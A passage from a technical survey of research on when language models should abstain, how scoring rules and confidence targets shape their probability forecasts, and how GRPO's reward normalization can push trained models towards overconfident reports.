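The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, which is appropriate because a penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right. Telling the models to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was below it. The table shows average points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, for penalties of 10 and above. The points are divided by 1 + λ to make different penalties comparable.

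| Model | Average stated confidence | Points, model decides | Points, threshold applied outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The outside threshold improved all ten models' scores, but none reached zero, the score for abstaining every time. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can detect their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. That explains only part of the failure on this test, because the models' stated confidence was also badly wrong, with calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85. GPT-5-nano probably came closest to zero because it seldom reported confidence as high as 91%. On graduate-level science questions, where several models were much better calibrated, the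 threshold raised three of them slightly above zero.

Models respond better when the prompt states the threshold. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and told it to answer only if it was more than T% confident, varying T from 0 to 100. It abstained more as T rose, and more on questions where its confidence, measured beforehand from the probabilities it gave the options, was low. But it was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a T of only about 46. The same instruction had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B until the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and picked one that worked.

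The two experiments used different models and questions, so the form of the instruction may not explain the whole difference. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) compared the forms directly. It gave models a probability threshold, how much worse one error was than the other, or the odds of a bet, with numbers chosen so that all three called for the same choice. The cases involved screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, a single number per case, read as the model's degree of belief, predicted most of its choices. A formula fitted to two of the framings also accurately predicted choices in the third. Both kinds of prediction were much less accurate for weaker models.

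That suggests the rigidity Wang and colleagues found is partly a weakness of less capable models. But a model's choices can be predictable and still be poor. Smolin and Wilder's formula includes a term for general caution, so it would fit well even if a model always demanded too much certainty, as GPT-4o did.

Stated probabilities may also leave out relevant information that influences a model's decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability contained all the relevant information behind the decision, also knowing the decision would not help predict the true diagnosis. It did help, though only slightly for the strongest models. An outside rule that uses only the stated probability loses this extra information.

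### Training a model to follow a stated target

If models don't apply thresholds well by default, a developer can try to train them to. Adam Kalai and co-authors proposed a suitable rule in their 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The instructions state a confidence target t, and the scoring gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 9 points at 90% and 99 points at 99%. A model with a chance q of being right can expect

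q − (1 − q) t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive exactly when q is above t. The costs are in the prompt, so one model could in principle serve a cautious hospital and a pub quiz team.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in preliminary experiments. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO, drawing a new target between 0 and 1 for each training example. The model learned to abstain more, but it abstained about equally often at every target, including zero, where abstaining gains nothing. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on so many targets at once. They then had the model state its confidence instead, with a reward averaged over all possible targets.

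He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more specific cause, which is that the way GRPO normalizes rewards can cancel the size of the penalty. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight responses are wrong and four abstain, the abstentions earn 0 and the wrong answers earn −1 each at a target of 50%. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstentions end up with +1 and the wrong answers with −1. At a target of 90%, each wrong answer earns −9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the results are again +1 and −1.

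The same thing happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome. The target affects the update only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Ordinary question weights would also have no effect, because they multiply every reward in the group and the division cancels them.

He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. In the example, the wrong answers then get −0.5 at the lower target and −4.5 at the higher one. But prompts with high targets then produce updates large enough to outweigh the rest and make training unstable, so He and colleagues multiply all the rewards for a prompt by (1 − t)^b. This is a question weight, since t is fixed and visible in the prompt. The expected reward for answering becomes (1 − t)^(b−1) (q − t), which is still positive exactly when q is above t. They raise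 b gradually from 0 to 1, so high targets count heavily at first and less later.

Their ablations show that a weight can matter a lot in practice even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. With b fixed at 0, the model learned early to distinguish the targets, but its abstention rate swung sharply. It hardly distinguished them with b fixed at 1. It also failed to distinguish them when the researchers put the division back.

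On eight sets of test questions, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%, still short of the target. The shortfall varied by subject. Pooled over all the questions, accuracy was below target by an average of 1.3 percentage points for this model and 0.1 for a 30-billion-parameter model. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, the shortfall was about 38 points for the smaller model and 37 for the larger, almost the same as for models with no training in abstention.

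Removing the division isn't always enough. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, left it out when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on factual questions with three targets. Raising the target from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions answered by about 2 percentage points, both for this model and for a comparison model that saw the targets in its prompts but was trained with one fixed penalty. The average results favoured the varying penalty, but the three training runs disagreed, and the difference could have been chance.

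The two papers are more compatible than they first appear. Terven and colleagues gave a reward of 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. This is He and colleagues' reward with b fixed at 1, the version that failed when He and colleagues tested it. Terven's runs were also much smaller, using 504 questions compared with 30,000.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

The alternative is to have the model supply a probability and let ordinary software compare it with the threshold. He and colleagues compared their method with one such system, in which a model trained by RLCR stated its confidence and software discarded any answer whose confidence was below the target, t. They gave 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, and averaged over targets and questions. The system with the software threshold scored better than their method with the smaller model (0.235 against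 0.214) and worse with the larger one (0.236 against 0.261). The RLCR model had one weakness in that it stated its confidence only in tenths. A dam forecaster that did the same could not distinguish 5% from 9%, however carefully the official had worked out the threshold.

Terven and colleagues had more success when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a second copy to judge whether each answer was right, using 8,000 of the first copy's answers. They calibrated those judgments on 500 further questions and showed an answer only if its estimated probability of being right was above the target. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the system answered 30.9% and got 14.5% of those wrong. With the original model's own calibrated judgments, it answered 20.2% and got 23.0% of those wrong. On a second dataset, not used for calibration, the new judge again did better than the original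 model's judgments, but the system still scored slightly below zero, so it would have done better by always abstaining.

A threshold derived from costs is therefore only as good as the probabilities on the cases where people use it. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) measured how such thresholds can fail, using frozen models that output a score between 0 and 1. The scores were used, for example, to decide whether to let a message through a safety filter. The user sets a risk budget, such as "at most 5% of the messages let through may be harmful". If the scores were perfectly calibrated, letting through every message that scores below 0.05 would meet this budget, because an average of numbers below 5% is below 5%.

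Messoudi and Mansar tried three ways of choosing the threshold, with six budgets and 47 combinations of model and dataset, or 282 settings in all:

| Method | Settings with a measurable result | Share over budget | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold equal to the budget | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 points |
| Pick a threshold that met the budget on labelled data | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 points |
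| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 points |

Trusting the scores led to the worst failures, including one where 78% of what got through was harmful, against a budget of 5%. Picking a threshold on labelled data kept the overruns small, but they were frequent because a threshold that only just meets the budget on one sample will often exceed it on the next.

Learn Then Test adds a safety margin. It goes through candidate thresholds in an order fixed beforehand and counts the harmful cases each would let through in a labelled sample. It accepts a threshold only if a count that low would have at most a 10% chance of occurring when the true rate equals the budget, and it stops at the first failure. Because of this margin, it accepted no threshold in 129 of the 282 settings, so the system had to block everything. The method also needs a lot of data for rare events. Certifying a 5% budget takes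 at least 45 let-through cases, even if none are harmful, and certifying a budget of one in 10,000 takes at least 23,025.

A risk budget limits the average risk among the cases left alone, while the official's threshold, which is based on harms, applies to each case separately. Suppose 90 dams each have a 1% chance of failing and ten others each have a 40% chance. The average is 4.9%, so a 5% budget would allow the authorities to leave all hundred valleys occupied. But if failing to evacuate before a dam fails does ten times the harm of a needless evacuation, they should evacuate the valleys below the ten riskier dams.

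## Does honest emphasis improve the forecasts that matter?

The best remaining argument for emphasis in training is that a threshold applied outside the model works only as well as the model's probabilities near it. If an official has to tell a 5% risk from a 12% risk, the training score could give more weight to errors in that range. Sceptics reply that a plain proper score already rewards accuracy there, so emphasis may add nothing or reduce accuracy elsewhere.

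The sceptics are right when data are unlimited and the model is flexible enough, because every strictly proper score then leads to the same forecasts. In practice, data and models are limited, so the choice of score matters. For example, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that training on the CRPS tends to give narrower distributions than training on the logarithmic score. But theory doesn't guarantee that such a change will improve the forecasts.

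### Telling two forecasts apart

Most of the evidence is about comparing finished forecasts, usually with the Diebold–Mariano test. The test divides the average difference between two forecasters' scores by the estimated standard error of that average. If the ratio is above about 2 or below about −2, the forecaster with the better average score is declared the winner. A test has more power if it detects real differences more often.

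Lerch and colleagues, who described the forecaster's dilemma, doubted that even honest weighted scores add statistical power. Their argument rests on the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which applies when one of two forecast densities, f₀ and f₁, is the true one. Among all tests with the same rate of false alarms, the most powerful one adds up ln f₁(y) − ln f₀(y) over the observations and compares the total with a cutoff. That total is the difference between the forecasters' unweighted logarithmic rewards. A test based on a score that ignores some of the data can't be more powerful, even for a user who cares only about the tail.

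Their simulations supported this. In one, the truth was a normal distribution, the rival forecast had fatter tails, and the sample was just large enough to put five observations in the tail on average. That takes about 800 observations for a tail that starts at −2.5. The plain logarithmic score uses all of them, and it had much more power than the weighted scores for remote tails.

Lerch and colleagues then tried a case where neither forecast matched the true distribution, which had a fat upper tail. One forecast was an equal mixture of the true distribution and a normal distribution, and the other was the normal distribution alone. The mixture has the better expected score under any proper rule. But with 100 observations, tests based on the weighted scores stopped favouring the mixture as the region of interest moved further into the tail, and those based on the censored score and the threshold-weighted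 CRPS increasingly favoured the normal forecast. When no observation lands in the region, these two scores depend only on how much probability each forecast puts there, so the forecast with the thinner tail scores better.

Yes/no forecasts have the same problem. If 100 dams each have a 1% chance of failing, there is a 37% chance that none of them fails. When none fails, a forecaster who said 0.1% for each dam beats one who correctly said 1%, under every strictly proper score.

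On the US growth and inflation data, the drifting single-variable model mostly ranked first under the threshold-weighted CRPS, as it had under the plain CRPS. But the evidence for differences between pairs of models was generally weaker under the threshold weighting.

Holzmann and Klar replied that ignoring errors outside the region could not help in these simulations, because the competing forecasts were either both correct there or wrong by the same amount on both sides. They compared two other forecasts of a normal distribution, one with too fat a lower tail and one with too fat an upper tail. The two are equally wrong overall, and the plain scores picked the one with the correct upper half in about 2.5% of runs, no more than chance. A user who cares only about high values should prefer that forecast, and the censored score detected its advantage more often.

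They also proved a result for users who care only about the region, and so need to test which forecast matches the truth inside it, whatever happens outside. Among scores that depend only on the forecast inside the region, the censored likelihood score gives the most powerful test. Later, de Punder and colleagues extended this to all tests with the same rate of false alarms, including tests on time series. When the region covers every outcome, their theorem reduces to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, so the two camps are answering different questions. Both theorems assume that one of the forecasts is exactly right inside the region. If both are wrong, there is generally no single most powerful test.

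Stock returns show that emphasis helps when forecasters have opposite strengths, but discards useful evidence when one is better throughout. Holzmann and Klar compared a symmetric and a skewed model on 1,525 daily forecasts for Deutsche Bank shares. The plain logarithmic score showed no difference between them, with a ratio of −0.39. The censored score favoured the skewed model for falls of at least 1% (2.38) and leaned towards the symmetric one for gains (−1.93). On the S&P 500, a skewed, fat-tailed model did better than a normal one for both losses and gains, and the plain score showed its advantage more clearly (3.53) than the censored score for losses did (2.91).

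de Punder and colleagues applied censored scores to finance, inflation and temperature. In each application they started with six forecasting methods and repeatedly dropped the ones that a test could show to be worse. A more decisive score leaves fewer survivors. The table gives the average number of survivors under two rival scores, divided by the number under the censored score. A figure above 1 therefore favours censoring.

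| Forecast and region | Conditional score | Conditional score plus a logarithmic score for the region's total |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 returns, one day ahead, large losses | 2.38 | 1.20 |
| US inflation, six months ahead, near 2% | 2.67 | 1.69 |
| US inflation, six months ahead, far from 2% | 2.04 | 1.19 |
| Dutch temperature, one day ahead, hot days | 1.92 | 1.29 |
| Dutch temperature, three days ahead, hot days | 1.54 | 0.96 |
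| Average over all applications | 1.82 | 1.18 |

Most of the advantage disappears once the rival score also accounts for how often the region occurs. In simulations, de Punder and colleagues found that the added logarithmic part supplied most of the composite score's power far into the tail, and that the censored logarithmic score generally had the most power. But these comparisons leave out the plain scores, so they don't resolve Lerch's objection. A short list of surviving methods is also useful only if it includes the right ones, and with real data nobody knows which those are.

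For yes/no questions, censoring changes nothing, and threshold weights matter less than one might expect. Suppose one forecaster gives every dam a 3% chance of failing and another gives every dam 5%. Any strictly proper score favors the first forecaster if the share of dams that fail is below some cutoff, and the second if it is above. Only the cutoff depends on the score, and it barely moves, from 3.92% for the logarithmic rule to 4.00% for Brier and 4.06% for Beta(2,8). The choice of score matters much more when one forecaster is better at predicting dam failures and the other is better at predicting coin tosses.

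### Training one language model on five scores

Turtel and colleagues, who used Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), came closest to testing emphasis as a training reward for a language model. They trained gpt-oss-120b separately on five strictly proper scores, with the same 7,076 questions and the same settings each time. The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. One was whether US consumer prices in March 2026 would be at least 4% higher than a year earlier. They trained with a version of GRPO that keeps each reward on its own scale.

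The rewards were the two beta scores and the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores. The spherical score is the probability given to what happened, divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²). Each model then made five forecasts on each of 965 new questions, of which 28.5% resolved "yes". In the table, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" question.

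| Training reward | Brier reward | Log reward | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | −0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | −0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| None (base model) | −0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

The models trained with each of the five rewards all improved on the base model, and four of them had similar scores. The model trained with Beta(8,8), a reward that concentrates on thresholds near 50%, did worst of the five, even when Turtel and colleagues scored them all on Beta(8,8) itself.

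The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for low-probability questions, so it can't say directly whether Beta(2,8) helped there. It does score every model on the Beta(2,8) rule, in three ways:

| Training reward | One forecast per question | Median of five forecasts | All five forecasts, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −0.0991 | −0.0974 | −0.0993 |
| Brier | −0.1000 | −0.0958 | −0.0996 |
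| Spherical | −0.1000 | −0.0991 | −0.1017 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.0976 | −0.0979 | −0.1003 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.1111 | −0.1069 | −0.1093 |
| None (base model) | −0.1063 | −0.1045 | −0.1067 |

The model trained on Beta(2,8) leads only the column where each model gets a single forecast, and comes third in the other two. It would have led all three if emphasis had worked as hoped. With the median of five forecasts, the model trained on the plain Brier reward is best on Beta(2,8) and on the other four scores.

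Even this is only an indirect test of forecasts for rare disasters. Beta(2,8) puts about 7% of its weight on thresholds below 5% and 23% on thresholds below 10%, so a model can do well on it even if it can't tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk. The paper's calibration charts use equal-width bins, and the lowest of ten such bins also mixes 1% forecasts with 9% ones.

Turtel and colleagues also estimated where each model's improvement came from, using a statistical model that splits the expected Brier penalty into three parts. Bias is a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low, information is how far the forecasts respond to evidence that bears on the outcome, and noise is scatter unrelated to the outcome. Lower bias reduced the penalty most under every reward, by amounts ranging from 3.7% of the base model's penalty with Beta(8,8) to 6.6% with Beta(2,8). For the Brier-trained model, gains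 in information cut the penalty by another 3.7%, and lower noise cut it by only 0.4%. For the log-trained model, those figures were 1.3% and 2.6%. A user who can average several forecasts might prefer the Brier-trained model, since averaging removes some of the noise, while one who acts on a single forecast might prefer the log-trained model.

The scores of the leading models are too close to rank with confidence. Turtel and colleagues repeated the training for the logarithmic and Brier rewards with three random seeds. The Brier-trained models scored between −0.1635 and −0.1682 on the Brier reward, a wider range than the gap between the four best rewards in the main comparison. Even on that reward, they averaged slightly worse than the log-trained models (−0.1662 against −0.1651), and the AUC was the same.

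Two differences were more consistent across runs. Every log-trained run beat every Brier-trained run on the logarithmic reward, though that would happen by luck one time in twenty if the rewards were equivalent. The Brier-trained models also kept their estimated advantage in information, and the log-trained models kept their estimated advantage in noise. The logarithmic rule puts more weight than Brier on probabilities near 0% and 100%, so these differences are a hint that emphasis can shape what a model learns. The beta rewards had only one run each, so nobody knows whether their results would repeat.

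Each model also trained for only 200 steps with a batch size of 32, which covers at most 6,400 questions, less than one pass through the data. All the rewards used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others, and the models' average response length varied about sevenfold. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and don't present any score as the best in general. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, a forecasting company whose software built the question set.

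### Training weather models on strong winds

Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024) tested emphasis on the tail more directly in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds*, using two-day wind forecasts for 124 British weather stations. The UK's Met Office runs its weather simulation 18 times with slightly different starting conditions. A statistical model then turns the average and spread of those runs, and the time of year, into a probability distribution for the wind speed. The model has only eight adjustable parameters, so it can't fit calm days and storms equally well.

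They first tried the dishonest kind of emphasis, to show why the score has to be proper. They multiplied the CRPS by a weight that depended on the observed wind, with full weight above roughly the 90th percentile and progressively less below it. On very windy observations in new data, the resulting model's CRPS was 26.3% better than that of a model trained on the plain score. But this was an example of the forecaster's dilemma, because the model predicted strong winds far too often, and its Brier score for whether the wind would pass the threshold was 18% worse.

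Training on the threshold-weighted CRPS, which is proper, improved forecasts of extreme winds at various thresholds. It also made forecasts of ordinary winds worse, which Wessel and colleagues call a body–tail trade-off. They reduced this trade-off by adjusting the training weights and by linear pooling, which averages the distributions of different models.

More flexible models did not avoid the trade-off in the 2025 study of British wind speeds. Wessel and colleagues compared simple formulas with two kinds of neural network, one that outputs the parameters of a distribution and one that generates possible wind speeds. None of the three achieved *tail calibration*, which requires that winds above the threshold occur as often as the forecasts imply and that their strengths match the forecast distribution above the threshold. A shortage of extreme cases may explain this, since even a flexible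 model needs examples to learn from.

Wessel and colleagues then added a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training score. This could make forecasts of extreme winds more reliable, but it again worsened overall calibration and accuracy.

A designer who copies the idea for yes/no questions would need large batches. Suppose the penalty is the absolute gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happen, and each batch contains 100 dams, each with a 0.5% risk of failure. About 61% of batches would contain no failures, so forecasting 0% for every dam would give the smallest expected penalty. The model would learn to rule out disasters, even though the penalty was meant to improve forecasts of them.

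### Stronger models and the upper tail

Language models' forecasts of extreme outcomes may need some attention, because the usual tests can miss large errors there. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on quantities that can grow ever faster and then collapse. They ranked the models by a general index of capability and correlated that ranking with forecasting accuracy. A positive correlation means stronger models forecast better.

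One set of questions came from simulated games of FreeCiv, an empire-building computer game. Some asked whether an event would happen, such as whether the Romans would have more treasure at turn 180 than at turn 60. Others asked for an amount, forecast as five percentiles of a distribution. The correlation was +0.45 on the yes/no questions, which were scored by Brier. On the amounts, which were scored by the CRPS, it was +0.67 at the shortest horizon but −0.42 at the longest.

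The format of the questions doesn't explain the reversal. For the four quantities that often decline in the game, Merrill and colleagues turned the models' distributions into yes/no forecasts at a single threshold. The correlation was +0.50 when they scored these forecasts with the Brier score and −0.50 when they scored the original distributions with the CRPS.

The damage came from the 90th percentile, the level that the outcome should exceed one time in ten. Stronger models raised this figure to follow the growth, while their 10th percentile hardly moved. The CRPS penalizes a stated 90th percentile in proportion to a tenth of any overshoot or nine-tenths of any shortfall. Suppose a model raises its figure for an epidemic from 2,000 cases to 20,000. If the outbreak fades below 2,000, the higher figure adds 1,800 to the penalty, and if the outbreak reaches 20,000, it reduces the penalty by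 16,200. Raising the figure therefore lowers the expected penalty only if the outbreak gets that large more than one time in ten.

Outcome weights would make this error worse. If large outbreaks counted ten times as much, a forecaster could expect a better score by reporting the higher figure whenever the chance of such an outbreak was above about 1.1%. A threshold-weighted CRPS focused on high case numbers would still penalize the overshoot.

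The pattern also appeared outside the game. The correlation was −0.62 on synthetic epidemics but +0.61 on series that grew in a straight line before dropping, so a collapse alone doesn't make it negative. The correlation was also negative for COVID-19 cases (−0.54), US house prices (−0.67) and hyperinflation (−0.59). Merrill and colleagues chose those three cases knowing that the growth had ended, which made overshoots easier to find. The measles data are better evidence because they include all 1,339 usable US state-seasons from 1928 to 1962. In those data, the correlation fell from +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead. Influenza, which grew less explosively, showed no reversal.

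Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases. The correlation for COVID-19 rose to +0.39, but the correlation for hyperinflation didn't change. When forecasting Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize them, but followed the trend anyway and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

The study strongly supports scoring whole distributions, since a yes/no question at a single threshold can hide errors of this size. It is weaker evidence for training on a tail-weighted score, because none of the models were trained that way. In a comparison of four Llama 3.1 models, both larger size and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant made the overshoot worse, but that training didn't use forecasting scores. The plain CRPS also revealed the problem without extra emphasis, so a designer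 could start by asking models for distributions and training them on the plain CRPS.

### An experiment that could settle it

The missing experiment would train copies of one language model on the same questions, each with a different reward: plain Brier, plain logarithmic, or a threshold-weighted score built for a stated decision, such as Beta(1,10) for the official's 9.1% threshold. Another copy should be trained with the plain score but with more weight on dam questions, since that is the simplest alternative to a new formula. Each reward needs its own tuned learning rate and several random seeds.

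The researchers should decide before training how they will judge the results. The main measure could be the harm that results under a rule of evacuating whenever the forecast passes 9.1%, with calibration among forecasts below 10% as a check on honesty. A separate set of ordinary questions would show how much the emphasis worsens forecasts on them.

The test set has to be large. Suppose the true risk is 5%, and one model forecasts 5% while another forecasts 3%. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, researchers would need about 3,200 independent questions with the logarithmic reward, or 3,700 with Brier. If the true risk were 0.1% and the models forecast 0.1% and 0.06%, researchers would need about 170,000 questions with the logarithmic reward. Turtel and colleagues had 965 test questions covering risks of every size.

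News can't supply enough one-in-a-thousand events, but a simulator could. Researchers could save a game like FreeCiv at one moment, run it forward many thousands of times and count how often a disaster follows. They could then compare each model's forecast with a close estimate of the true probability instead of a single outcome. If the threshold-weighted reward reduced harm across seeds by more than question weights did, with an acceptable loss of accuracy on ordinary questions, designers would have a reason to use it. Comparing the two methods again on real questions with risks near 5% would show whether the benefit carries over from the game.

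## Does the training algorithm preserve the honest incentive?

Under a proper score, the honest report has the highest expected reward. But a training algorithm has only the rewards earned by a few sampled responses, which it converts into adjustments to the model's parameters. If that conversion treats the two outcomes differently, as it does in the standard form of GRPO, training can push a model away from honest reports even though the score is proper.

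### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

For a forecasting question whose outcome is already on record, one round of GRPO works as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, usually between 4 and 16, and each ends in a probability.
2. The scoring rule gives each response a reward. All the responses concern the same event, so the rule scores them against the same outcome.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.
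4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they are spread. (A tiny constant added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero.)
5. The number that comes out is the response's *advantage*. The algorithm makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

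Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance of an event, and four responses put it at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The table shows their Brier rewards and their average advantages, weighting the two outcomes 70 to 30:

| Report | Reward if it happens | Reward if it does not | Average advantage without step 4 | Average advantage with step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.16 | −0.36 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
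| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

The honest report of 70% has the highest advantage without the division, and 90% has the lowest. Dividing gives 90% the highest advantage and puts the honest report slightly below average, so training makes the honest report less likely.

### The division as a hidden outcome weight

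The rewards in this group have a standard deviation of 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it does not. Dividing by the standard deviation cuts the penalty for a wrong 90% forecast to about a third of its original size relative to the gain from a right one.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, worked out the general effect. Let σ₁ and σ₀ be the spreads of the group's rewards under the two outcomes, and m₁ and m₀ the average rewards. If the group is large enough that one response barely affects these figures, the expected advantage of reporting p is about

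q (S(p, 1) − m₁) / σ₁ + (1 − q) (S(p, 0) − m₀) / σ₀.

The averages m₁ and m₀ do not depend on p, so they don't affect which report is best. What remains is the expected reward under outcome weights of 1/σ₁ and 1/σ₀, and the tilted-report formula gives the best report:

t = (q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀).

With a belief of 70% and spreads of 0.1 and 0.3, the two terms are 7 and 1, so the model's target is 7/8, or 87.5%. The group of four above has almost the same target, 87.3%.

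The likelier outcome usually gets the larger hidden weight, and the threshold weights v(c) explain why. When a report moves slightly, a proper score changes in proportion to (1 − p)v(p) if the event happens and to p v(p) if it does not. In a group whose reports cluster tightly around p, the spreads are therefore in the ratio 1 − p to p, and v(p) cancels. Putting this ratio into the formula for t gives a simple rule in odds:

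target odds = honest odds × odds of the model's current reports.

If a model believes 70% and currently reports about 70%, its target is 84.5%. Once its reports reach 84.5%, the target rises to 92.7%, and then to 96.7%. Each move towards the extreme creates an incentive to move further. Only a belief of exactly 50% avoids this, because honest odds of 1 leave the current reports unchanged.

For the dam, this drift is dangerous because it lowers the forecast risk. When the honest forecast is 5%, the target is 0.3%. When the risk is 20%, the authorities should evacuate, but the target is first 5.9%, already below their 9.1% threshold, and then 1.5%. A designer who adopted a proper score to take disasters seriously would therefore be training the model to understate their risk.

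Deliberate outcome weights don't counteract the drift, because the division cancels them just as it cancels question weights. Ye and colleagues show that this holds for any positive multiplier attached to an outcome, apart from the effect of the tiny constant. If a designer set weights of 10 and 1 and later divided them out, the 0.3% would become 0.03%. In a tight group, threshold weights also cancel, so replacing the Brier reward with Beta(2,8) would hardly help.

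The designer also cannot divide out the hidden weights afterwards, as they could with weights they had chosen. The spreads differ from question to question and change as the model changes, so no single pair of weights applies throughout a training run.

GRPO became popular for training models on mathematics, where the division is mostly harmless. Each problem has a fixed set of correct answers, so there is no second outcome for the weights to favour. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO in effect maximizes an increasing function of the chance of a correct answer, and the division leaves the best policy for any one problem unchanged. The division can do harm when rewards are noisy, as a forecaster's always are. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing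 it improved results when a learned model supplied noisy rewards, and made little difference when rewards were noise-free.

### Training with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec began with a synthetic task where they knew the true probabilities. They made 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen chance of a "yes". The "language model" was essentially a table that learned, for each category, how often to state each whole percentage from 1 to 99. With a logarithmic reward and standard GRPO, the model ended up reporting 1% for every category with a true chance below 50% and 99% for every category above it, as the odds rule implies.

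They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on real biological data. The model had to state the chance that suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a cell trait, which was described by 15 marker genes. The correct answers came from a laboratory experiment on about 2,000 genes, and they tested the model on genes that were not in the training set.

In the table, AUC again measures how well the forecasts rank the questions. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group, while PPO subtracts the reward predicted by a second trained model. Neither divides by the spread.

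| Algorithm | ECE, synthetic | ECE, genes | AUC, synthetic | AUC, genes | Accuracy, synthetic | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 75% | 67% |

Accuracy barely moved because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, and the drift never moves an honest forecast to the other side. A team that monitored accuracy alone would miss the problem. The lower AUC reflects lost information, since a model that outputs 99% for both a 55% chance and a 95% chance can no longer rank them.

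The gene figures for standard GRPO come from late in training. Its reward on validation data started falling early, but Bereket and Leskovec kept training to see where the forecasts would settle. A team that stopped when the reward began to fall would have seen less miscalibration. The other methods' forecasts are well calibrated only for the balanced set. Strong effects are rare in the original experiment, but the researchers sampled equal numbers of strong and weak ones, so the predicted probabilities of a strong effect are too high for an ordinary laboratory, as with a set of dams enriched with failures.

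The same pattern appears with news events. In the Polymarket study by Turtel and colleagues, a model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0 or 1. It gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance, which was unlikely but possible. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts fell in those ranges.

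But removing the division also made some of the second model's answers switch between English and Chinese mid-sentence or break into fragments. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations, and trained on the larger set of questions. Both problems then became less pronounced, and 13.1% of forecasts fell in the extreme ranges.

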